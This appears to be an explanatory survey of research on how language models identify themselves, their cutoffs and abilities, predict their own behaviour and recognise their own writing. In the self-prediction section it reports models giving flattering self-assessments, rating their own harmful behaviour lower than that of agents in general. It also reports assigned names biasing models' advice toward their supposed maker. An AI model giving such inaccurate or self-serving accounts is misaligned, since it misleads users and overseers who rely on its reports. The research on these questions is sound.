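| Doubao Seed 2.0 Code (ByteDance) | 57.3% | 97.3% | 56.4% | 10.0% |
| hy3-preview (Tencent) | 59.1% | 98.2% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 3.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

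A test in one language can therefore miss nearly all of a model's errors. Someone who questioned hy3-preview only in simplified Chinese would think that it names its developer correctly.

Wrong names can also come from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This happens most obviously when some of those outputs contain the other model's name. If thousands of training examples begin with "I'm Claude", the new model will learn to write that too. A developer could prevent this by deleting or replacing the name.

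A model trained on another model's answers can start claiming to be that model, even if the answers never name it. In the OLMo experiment, the researchers also had other models answer the same kind of everyday questions, and again removed anything that mentioned an AI model or company. Training on 1,000 answers from Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of answers in which OLMo claimed to be Claude to 52.8%, from 2.8% after training on the human answers. Answers from Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same effect. GPT-4o's answers raised the share of claims to be GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

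The most likely explanation is that the base model already associated a certain style of writing with Claude. When training taught it to write in that style, it also began to claim more often to be Claude. To test this, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English, with lines such as "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro". The increase in Claude claims nearly vanished in two of the three models they tried. In the third, DeepSeek V3.1, it shrank from 66 percentage points to 28, so something in the content of the answers also mattered for that model.

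Two other findings fit the same account. The effect was larger in base models with more recent training text, which contains more AI writing. Pythia was the only one of the nine models tested that did not call itself GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. The retrained models also tended to name older and better-known members of the teacher's family instead of the teacher itself, so they must have taken the name from pretraining. The experiment is small, with one training run per condition and 22 questions asked eight times each, but the jump from 2.8% to 52.8% is unlikely to be due to chance.

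Developers can override this in post-training by including many examples in which the assistant gives the right name. When these are plentiful, the model rarely gives another name. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used adversarial prompts to draw out false identities. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B claimed to be another known model at a rate of 0.208, compared with 0.001 for the post-trained version. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 0.288 to 0.082. If the examples are few, or cover only one language or a few ways of asking, pretraining largely determines which name the model gives in response to other prompts.

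That would explain why some models give many different wrong names. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers in the 190-model sweep, and these included more than a dozen identities. When the early Kimi K2 models gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron seems to lack a settled identity, while something in Kimi's training favoured Claude as the answer.

### From a wrong name to an accusation

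When a model gives the wrong name for itself, people often take this as evidence that it was copied from another model. Li and colleagues surveyed 208 users, and 29.81% thought the most likely cause was that the model had plagiarised another. When a Chinese model calls itself Claude, commentators infer that its developer distilled Claude, a conclusion that depends on three premises.

1. The model itself produced the name, without a hidden prompt or a leading question.
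2. The name came from training on text that Claude wrote, and not merely from text about Claude.
3. The developer collected Claude's text for training on purpose, and did not simply pick it up from the web.

In June and July 2026, users reported that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot, had identified themselves as Claude. Berczi and Kim (2026), in *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, tested both models with an empty system prompt. GLM gave its own name in all ten runs. On 17 July, Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in four of ten runs. With so small a sample, the true rate was probably between 17% and 69%. Kimi K3 gave the right name in every run when they repeated the test on 20 July.

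Berczi and Kim also summarise a parallel study by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which comparison models from Qwen and OpenAI never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each. Kimi K3 did claim this, mostly in response to one phrasing of the question. The behaviour therefore seems real and specific to Kimi, but sensitive to wording.

It is harder to show that the name came from Claude's own writing. One argument is that other traits of Claude came with it. Greenblatt found that when he wrote the start of Kimi K3's answer, the model completed it with dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". This shows that Kimi K3 has detailed knowledge of Claude, but Claude models never use those identifiers for themselves, so Kimi K3 is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's ordinary answers. It could have learned them from technical documentation, public code or records of API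 calls.

Berczi and Kim looked for a deeper inheritance from Claude by adding "You are Claude" to the system prompt and measuring how behaviour changed. On questions about topics that are politically sensitive in China, GLM gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time when told it was Claude. The share of its responses with phrases typical of Claude, such as "I want to be direct with you", rose from 12% to 42%, compared with 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

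Both changes have other explanations. Describing GLM's developer as a Western lab, without naming Claude, also raised the share of uncensored answers, to between 62% and 81%. GLM also exaggerated Claude's style. When told it was Claude, it wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of responses, compared with 1% for Sonnet. Berczi and Kim read this as a stereotype of Claude learned from training text. Kimi K3's behaviour and style barely changed when they told it it was Claude, although it was the model that had claimed the name unprompted.

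Some developers probably train their models specifically not to identify as ChatGPT, because so many models used to do so. According to RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026), a press account of Berczi and Kim's tests, Google's Gemma accepted the identity "Claude" in every run and "ChatGPT" in none. If training blocks "ChatGPT", a model may name the next most familiar assistant instead. Its claim to be Claude would then be as much evidence that the developer suppressed "ChatGPT" as that the developer used Claude's outputs.

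A model's giving the wrong name can't establish that its developer deliberately collected another model's outputs. The best evidence of that comes from account records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and similar records, not from what their models call themselves. Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders can't inspect the records, but the records bear directly on who queried Claude, unlike a model's answer about its identity.

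Whether Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3 remains disputed. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a US official said it did. On the same day, Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim.

A rough comparison of Anthropic's figures with ZenMux's data does not support using wrong names to gauge the amount of distillation. Anthropic attributed the most exchanges to MiniMax, over 13 million, and 3.4 million to Moonshot. In ZenMux's data, however, MiniMax's three models named Anthropic in under 2% of answers and Moonshot's two models never did. LongCat named Anthropic in 41.2% of answers, although its developer was not among the three companies Anthropic accused in February. The comparison isn't decisive, because the models ZenMux tested may have been trained differently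 from those Anthropic was describing.

Lee and colleagues scored how often adversarial prompts could make a model contradict its official identity, and treated a higher score as a sign of more distillation. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek V3 gave the largest number of suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. A separate measure, the similarity of each model's answers to GPT-4o's, also ranked Qwen-Max and DeepSeek V3 high and Doubao low.

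That agreement is some evidence for the method, but their comparison of base and post-trained models counts against it. They concluded that base models show more distillation. However, a post-trained model starts from the base model's weights and keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. When the score falls from 0.208 to 0.001, the model has become less likely to give a false name, since post-training can't erase its history of training on other models' outputs. Krishna and Jain are more cautious, calling their own results correlative and not concrete evidence of distillation.

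If Kimi's claim to be Claude showed that it was distilled from Claude, then Claude Sonnet 4.6's claim to be DeepSeek would show that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek, which hardly anyone believes. An occasional wrong name therefore proves nothing about distillation, but a frequent and consistent one may still be evidence of it. Claude's errors are rare and depend on language, while the early Kimi models persistently called themselves Claude, even in English.

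Li and colleagues tried to rule out copying. They had the confused models and the models they claimed to be answer questions from a standard dataset, then compared how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Two versions of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart on the study's scale, while the confused models differed markedly from the models they named. Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, or confident inventions, rather than signs of copying.

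The comparison is good evidence that these products were not just another company's model relabeled. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, since a model can learn from another's answers and still use parts of speech in different proportions. Some models from unrelated companies also looked similar on one part of the dataset and different on another. Li and colleagues also assumed that the developers acted in good faith.

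In a newer comparison, *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had leading models guess which company's AI had written a story or article. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but the guessers usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. The Kimi K3 result is independent of what the model calls itself. It seems to conflict with Berczi and Kim's finding that Kimi K3 rarely used Claude's characteristic phrases, though Berczi and Kim chose those phrases by hand and looked only at answers to a few scenarios about lying.

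The OLMo experiment gives a rough idea of how much a single wrong name should change anyone's mind. By Bayes' rule, the answer "I am Claude" multiplies the odds that a model trained on Claude's outputs by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(says Claude | trained on Claude's outputs) ÷ P(says Claude | not trained on them)

For the OLMo base model, the ratio is 52.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 19. Someone who started with a 20% estimate of the chance of such training should raise it to about 83%. For a claim to be GPT, the ratio is only 70.5 ÷ 45.5, or about 1.5, which should raise the same estimate to about 28%. ChatGPT is so common in training text that even a model with no special exposure to its answers often claims to be ChatGPT.

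A released chatbot would have different ratios, which nobody outside the company can measure. Post-training can push both probabilities close to zero. The OLMo comparison was with human-written answers, but a real developer's web data may include plenty of Claude's writing that users have posted. Training on that data makes a model more likely to claim to be Claude even without deliberate distillation, so the claim is weaker evidence that deliberate distillation took place.

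A wrong name shows that the model's identity training failed for that prompt and that its training text made another name likely. If the model gives the same wrong name across many phrasings and languages, and its prose also resembles the named model's, it is reasonable to suspect that it was trained on that model's outputs. Even then, the name doesn't show how the developer got the text, how much of it they used or whether it contributed to the model's abilities. A correct name doesn't show that a model was trained without another model's outputs, either. Kimi K3 stopped calling itself Claude within three days, too quickly for Moonshot to have built a new model from scratch.

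### When a different name may not be a mistake

Some researchers object to calling all of this confusion. On their view, an AI's identity may be a persona, a stable character that training creates, and some personas could run on more than one model. The researcher behind the 102-model sweep suggests that a persona that transfers easily is arguably still itself on another model's weights, while the case is weaker for one that depends closely on its original weights. If Kimi had really acquired Claude's character, "I'm Claude" might be a defensible answer to "Who are you?".

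The tests so far suggest that a model that adopts another model's name usually adopts little of its character. In a follow-up to the OLMo experiment, training on Claude's answers led a large Qwen model to claim to be Claude in 40.3% of answers. Yet in all five samples it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, while the Claude model that supplied the training answers called its status "complex and contested". Kimi K3 resembled Claude on Berczi and Kim's safety tests, but it also resembled GPT-5.2.

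Most users want to know which company made the model, and even a complete transfer of persona would not change that. Moonshot trained Kimi K3's weights, so "Anthropic made me" would be false whatever character the model took on. The persona view also does not help with a model like Perceptron Mk1, which names different companies in different answers.

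## Naming the tier, version, training cutoff and abilities

A full model name usually has three parts. In Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude is the family, Haiku is the tier (the size or grade) and 4.5 is the version. Most leading models name the right developer when asked, but few can give their full name without help.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, built by Laine, Chughtai and colleagues in 2024, tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Even the best model at the time scored far below a human baseline on some tasks. Models have since become much better at most other kinds of task.

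*CAPTA* (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs. Only 8.0% of the answers gave the exact model. Another 12.8% gave the right generation or series, and 43.6% gave only the developer or family. The rest were wrong, with 10.4% naming a different model from the same developer and 25.2% naming another developer's model.

The 8.0% comes entirely from Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3, which were each right in all ten of their answers. The other 23 models were never right. Four Qwen models answered just "Qwen" in 39 of 40 cases. A developer can evidently give a model its exact name, in training or in a hidden system prompt, but most developers hadn't.

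In December 2026, Variengien found the same gap in the newest Claude and OpenAI models. Without a system prompt, the Claude models could not tell whether they were Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, or whether they were Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

### An example: Claude Haiku 4.5

A user of LangChain, a toolkit for building software with language models, described a typical case in the forum post *Why are LLMs misidentifying themselves?* The user called Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's API, with no system prompt, and asked for its exact name, including the number, and its knowledge cutoff date. The model replied that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that its knowledge was last updated in April 2024. The metadata that the API attaches to each response listed the model as "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001".

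The model was right about its family and developer but wrong about its tier, version and cutoff. *FinCutBench* (2026), which measures how recent a model's knowledge of financial facts is, cites Anthropic's official dates for Haiku 4.5, with reliable knowledge up to February 2025 and training data up to July 2025. The benchmark's own measurement was also February 2025. Haiku 4.5's knowledge therefore extended about ten months past April 2024, the cutoff it gave. Anthropic published that same cutoff for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the wrong name and date probably both came from text about that older model.

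Grok 4 identified itself as Grok-1.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro as Gemini 1.0 Pro. The user worried that the requests were going to the wrong models, but it is much more likely that each model gave a name that was common in its training text. Misrouting would require three companies to each substitute an older model from the same family while recording the requested one in the metadata. The post shows only one answer per model, but all three wrong answers named an older model.

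### Why models don't know their exact names

The main reason is that Haiku 4.5's training data ended about three months before the date in its official name, so the data could have included a great deal about Claude 3.5 Sonnet but almost nothing about Haiku 4.5.

Companies also seem to settle on names late. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) says that at the large labs, one team spends months on pretraining while others look for better ways to post-train the most recent base model. Improvements in post-training often become minor versions, and a lab may distil one finished model into several smaller ones to create the tiers. It may even release a model built on a half-finished base if that model already beats the previous one. If this is right, a company may not know during pretraining how many models will come out of the run, let alone what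 it will call them.

Several models can also share one base. Shankar gave models a multiple-choice quiz about what happened on particular days and looked for the date after which their errors rose. For all the Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards, that date was around the end of December 2025, so Shankar guesses that they come from a single pretraining run. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, but models with the same base would have nearly the same knowledge of the world and couldn't use it to work out which model they were.

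That leaves post-training and the system prompt. A developer could add examples with the exact name to post-training, but would need different examples for each tier and version. A line in the system prompt is easier to change and is enough for people who use the developer's own app.

### What the system prompt changes

A system prompt can give a model its correct name, no name, a wrong name or a persona that a business has chosen. Lehr and colleagues' 2025 experiments nearly cover all four cases.

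In July 2025, GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website repeated a system prompt whose opening line identified it as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. When researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it corrected them every time. But the recovered line included only the model's family, not the name GPT-4o, and the model filled in the version with an older name, either GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo.

A model's account of its system prompt is also a self-report and can be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, recited a system prompt that dated its last knowledge update to August 2023. The same sentence appeared in Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3 in early 2024. Sonnet 4 gave the current date correctly, so it was evidently reading some real text, but it may have filled in the rest from memory.

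Through the API, with no system prompt, GPT-4o usually said that it was based on GPT-4. But when asked which version of Claude it was, it routinely said that it was based on Claude 2.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash also typically accepted that it was Claude, and added that Anthropic had trained it. The four reasoning models in the study nearly always resisted such leading questions.

**A wrong name.** Lehr and colleagues measured how an assigned name affects a model's preferences by replacing "me" and "they" in their word-association task with good and bad words, such as "love" and "war". An answer favours GPT if it pairs GPT with a good word or the rival with a bad one, so a model with no preference would favour GPT in 50% of its answers.

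| Where GPT-4o ran and what the system prompt told it | Rival | Answers favouring GPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website, standard prompt | Gemini | 98% |
| API, no system prompt | Gemini | 53% |
| API, "You are ChatGPT" | Gemini | 94% |
| API, told it was Gemini | Gemini | 0.2% |
| API, "You are ChatGPT" | Kingo (fictional) | 92% |
| API, told it was Kingo | Kingo (fictional) | 0.1% |

GPT-4o's preference followed the assigned name almost completely. If its weights had contained a firm identity, the false line should have had less effect. The effect was somewhat weaker on Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, 56% of its answers still favoured Gemini, down from 99%. Mentioning a name without assigning it didn't have the same effect, since the line "You are not ChatGPT" often increased the preference for the rival.

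A wrong name also affected the models' advice. In one test, the researchers posed as a hospital representative and asked for a medical chatbot's safety rating on a seven-point scale. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.8 and a Gemini-powered one 4.6. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, the scores were 4.6 and 5.1. Across tests of this kind, the models' ratings favoured the option that matched their assigned identity about 66% of the time. These are small differences on old models, but someone asking for advice would have no reason to suspect that a line about the model's name had influenced it.

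The closest evidence on business personas comes from Lehr and colleagues, who invented a model called Kingo and its maker, Ramp AI. GPT-4o's training data can't have included anything about Kingo, yet one line in the system prompt made it prefer Kingo to GPT in nearly every answer. A model will apparently adopt any name that a business gives it.

Unlike Kingo, a real persona is the true name of a product. If a bank did call its assistant Kingo, "I'm Kingo" would correctly answer a customer who asked which product this is, but it would give no information about the underlying model. If the customer also asked about the model and the prompt didn't name it, the answer would have to come from training and would be subject to the errors described above. The Kingo experiments measured only preferences, so they don't show how models answer that question.

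### Knowing when its knowledge ends

A training cutoff is the date at which a model's training text stops. The last months before the cutoff are thinly covered, because people go on writing about an event for years, so Anthropic publishes one date for reliable knowledge and a later one for the training data.

The official cutoff dates are mostly accurate. *FinCutBench* found that the dates for Claude and Gemini were close to its own measurements, while OpenAI's were somewhat early. Opus 5 is an exception. Its published cutoff is May 2026, but Shankar found that it had no more knowledge than earlier models with a January cutoff, even about new versions of software packages.

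Models have some information about their own cutoffs, although Haiku 4.5's answer suggests otherwise. When Shankar asked models for today's date, their answers correlated fairly well with the cutoffs estimated from the quiz. Asking for the date may work better than asking for the cutoff, since a model can't answer by repeating a date from an older model's documentation. Shankar had to leave out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API inserts the real date into every request.

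The most detailed test comes from finance. Researchers check whether a model can forecast prices by having it "predict" past ones. This is pointless if the model has already read the results, so some researchers ask it what it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested such answers with 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, share prices and interest rates. Models first had to pick the right value from a short list. In a second version, each value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess.

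GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge both fell off for dates after the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B did worse, because its accuracy dropped to chance for dates after the middle of 2021 but its claims of knowledge continued up to early 2023.

GPT-5 was much less reliable at reporting whether it knew individual facts from before its cutoff. It said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51. Qian and colleagues report that it answered questions about 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of them.

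Those two figures exaggerate the gap. The 76% comes from 1,340 harder facts, which exclude the ones a model could get right by repeating last month's value, while the 38% comes from all 2,226. On the harder facts alone, the paper's figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%. It would also have got some answers right by luck. If a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest with a 27% chance of success, its accuracy is:

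accuracy = k + 0.27 × (1 − k)

An accuracy of 76% then means GPT-5 knew about 67% of the facts. The next table applies this rough correction to all four larger models.

| Model | Accuracy | Share known, after correcting for guessing | Share it claimed to know | Accuracy on facts it claimed to know | Accuracy on facts it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
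| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

GPT-5 is too cautious. It is nearly always right when it claims to know something, but it denies knowing much that it does know. Llama claims to know far more than it does. DeepSeek claims to know about the right number of facts but is often wrong about which ones it knows, so its claims are the least informative of the four models'. GPT-4o does best. The correction treats knowledge as all-or-nothing, so a model that can rule out two of the four values will look more knowledgeable than it is.

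Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the previous month reduced how often it claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, so the instruction doesn't work for testing forecasts. As self-reports, its denials of knowing the outcome are closer to role-play than to error, because the prompt asked the model to answer as it would have on that date.

### Estimating its own abilities

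Variengien also asked models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable is one of Anthropic's strongest models and Haiku is its small, cheap tier. Their estimates therefore reveal little about either model's ability.

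Variengien then gave the models web access and the ability to write and run code, so they could test themselves. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the change came from models that worked out their training cutoff and concluded that they must be a model released after it. That reasoning is sound, but it gives only the earliest possible release date and can't distinguish tiers that came out together or versions with the same base.

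A model can solve very hard problems and still underrate itself, because it has no memory of solving such problems in training. Variengien suspects that models base their estimates more on training text about older, weaker systems, which would explain why the estimates are too low. Solving a problem during a self-test may not improve a model's estimate much unless it also knows how other models do on the same problem.

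### Predicting its own behaviour

People also ask models how they would behave, for example whether they would give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. *Strangers to Themselves* compared models' predictions with their actual behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests for flattery, bias, lying under pressure and rule-breaking by agents. It tested nine models from six labs, three of them both with and without reasoning.

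Each evaluation measured how often a model showed a behavior across a range of situations. The flattery test, for example, measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. The researchers then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject, and Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for all of them.

They scored predictions by correlation, where 1 means the predictions perfectly track which situations have higher rates and 0 means no tracking at all.

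| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only an outline of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts its own behaviour after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the same questions but predicts "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models see the questions and predict their own behaviour | 0.35 |
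| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself in particular did not, and the best predictor in the table doesn't involve asking a model anything.

On academic tests, models showed little individual behaviour to predict, because they mostly find the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in those scores was specific to a model. On tests of whether agents follow company policy, the share was as high as 97%, but self-predictions were still weak. Those results are harder to predict, however, because the model saw only the start of a long interaction.

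Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. They put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on the academic test, which seems to conflict with Variengien's finding that models underrate their abilities. Both can be true if a model's idea of AI agents in general comes from older systems, since it could then rate itself above them and still underrate itself.

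Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not describe themselves measurably better than the smaller models, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement. Giving models a record of their own past behaviour raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted those models better than they predicted themselves, with a correlation of 0.28, so the improvement isn't evidence that the models have privileged access to themselves.

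The researchers also trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before it.

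## Recognising a text it wrote earlier

If someone pastes an essay into a new conversation and asks a chatbot whether it wrote the essay, the context contains no record of where the text came from. The model could recognise the essay only by its style and content, or by how closely the words match what it would have predicted.

A text usually contains enough information to identify the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% by chance. Distinguishing four sizes of the same Qwen model was harder, with 59.8% accuracy compared with 25% by chance. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced accuracy, so much of the identifying information is in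 word choice. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased or translated the texts.

That classifier had thousands of labelled examples from each chatbot. Researchers disagree about whether a model can recognise its own writing without such training.

### Three ways to ask

In the simplest test, researchers show the model one text and ask whether the model wrote it, yes or no. The result depends heavily on the model's general tendency to answer yes.

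Asking a model which of two texts it wrote prevents it from claiming both or neither. It also lets the model compare them, which makes the task easier. But some models favour whichever text comes first or second, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders. A model can also do well by choosing the longer or better text, if its own texts tend to be longer or better.

In the third format, the model picks the author from a list, so it needs some knowledge of the other candidates and of its own name. As the previous section showed, most models don't know their exact name.

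### The early dispute

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognise their own summaries of news articles. Each model was shown its own summary alongside one by another model or a person, and tried to pick out its own. All three scored above 50%, and GPT-4 reached 73.5%. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from human ones. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%.

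Results were much weaker when the models had to answer yes or no to whether they had written a text. GPT-4 answered no for almost every text, including its own summaries, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes. Only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any real extent.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They based their test on the security questions that banks ask customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them recognise themselves, such as a request to invent an entity with three unusual powers. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

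Some models scored well above chance and others well below it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The models mostly agreed on whose answers to choose, and the pattern was the same when they were asked which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the answer they considered best. Choosing this way makes a strong model appear to recognise its own answers and a weak one appear to mistake its rivals' answers for its own.

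Length can mislead in the same way. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that this small model could distinguish its texts from other models' in three of four datasets (in the DOLLY dataset, the only other model was its base version). The model relied partly on length. When they cut all texts to the same length, it lost most of this ability, but it could still tell its own texts from human ones. On single texts, it was right 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the base version stayed at about 50%. This suggests that post-training taught the model something about how it writes, though it may only have learned how chatbots generally write.

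### Ten models and a 90% baseline

The most striking negative result comes from *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length, first answering yes or no to whether it had written the text and, in a separate test, choosing the author from a list of the ten models.

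Each judging model had written only a tenth of the texts it saw, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none scored above 90.0%. Bai and colleagues describe this as a consistent failure of self-recognition.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because other models' texts count for nine tenths of the score:

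accuracy = 0.1 × hit rate + 0.9 × (1 − false alarm rate)

A model exceeds 90% accuracy only if its hit rate is more than nine times its false alarm rate. The table shows how four hypothetical judges would score on the 1,000 texts. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the judge's own texts and everyone else's.

| Judge | Own texts claimed, of 100 | Others' texts claimed, of 900 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
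|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 50% | Undefined |
| Always answers "yes" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 50% | Undefined |
| Claims texts freely | 80 | 180 | 80% | 80% | 1.68 |
| Rarely claims texts | 20 | 9 | 91% | 60% | 1.48 |

The judge that often claims texts as its own is better at telling its writing from others' than the judge that rarely does, yet it scores ten points below the 90% baseline. A score of 90% or lower therefore doesn't show whether a model can recognise its own writing.

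The real models differed greatly in how often they answered "yes". DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never did, while GLM answered "yes" for nearly half of all texts. Gemini usually answered "yes" to long texts. This probably explains the lowest score, 11.4%, since a model that always answered "yes" would score 10%.

Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of claimed texts that were the model's own with the share of its own texts that it claimed. Every model scored below 30%. Always answering "yes" would score 18%, and the imaginary judge who claims texts freely would score 44%. The results are therefore evidence against strong recognition in the models that often answered "yes", but they don't rule out a weak ability.

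The test can't show whether the four models that almost never claimed a text as their own were unable to recognise it or reluctant to say so. In one case, GPT-5's written reasoning leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which suggests reluctance.

Choosing from a list avoids the 90% problem, but the models did no better. They named the right author for 10.9% of texts of one length and 10.3% of the other, where chance is 10%. (The paper's introduction and results section assign these figures to opposite lengths.) GPT and Claude models received 94.0% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones, though they had written only 40% of the texts. Only five models ever named themselves on short texts, and only four on long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right about all its own texts without needing to recognise them.

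Most of these errors can't have come from models not knowing their own family. When Bai and colleagues asked the models who they were, nine gave the right family every time, but GLM identified itself as Claude in half of its answers. Reminding the models of the ten possible authors also made little difference.

The models' reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with a few famous names. It also contained plain mistakes. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name because it thought no such model had been released. It also attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", although Gemini had written the text and used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

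These results may not hold for current models, because Claude Opus 5.5 reliably named the company behind a text in Desai and colleagues' test. Naming the company is easier than naming the exact model, but a model that can do it can rule out most texts it didn't write.

### How format and quality change the result

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers ran the tests. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models in several formats, using summaries, conversations, answers to safety-related questions, and code. It scored yes-or-no answers by balanced accuracy, so a model that always answered "no" scored 50%.

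They confirmed that text quality matters a great deal. They estimated it from each model's rating on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Models easily picked out their own texts when the other writer had a much lower rating, but often scored below chance when the other writer had a higher one. The rating gap explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in each model's accuracy. In the two-text format, models that often identified their own text correctly also tended to choose it as the better one.

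St. Amand and colleagues then estimated how accurate each model would be against a writer with the same rating. The table shows some of these estimates.

| Model | Choice between two texts | Yes or no on one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
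| Average of 23 model set-ups | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Most models stayed above chance, so Davidson and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. Some of the remaining performance may not be recognition, because the Arena rating measures a model's general quality rather than the quality of a particular text. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length, which had accounted for much of Llama 3's apparent ability.

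Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a pasted essay is a yes-or-no test, a format in which average accuracy is only 54%. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 54% of its own texts and 46% of comparable texts by other models. If the essay was equally likely to be by this model or another, a "yes" raises the probability that this model wrote it from 50% to just 54%. The answer is more informative when the alternative is a human writer, but "yes" may then mean only that the essay sounds like a chatbot.

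### Signals that may not reach the answer

A model can contain information about authorship without using it in its answer. Ackerman and Panickssery found an example in a small Llama model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's words. In one dataset, where people and the model had continued the same passages, the model's version had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs. Yet its judgements about which text it had written barely followed perplexity, and in most comparisons it would have done better by choosing the one with the lower score.

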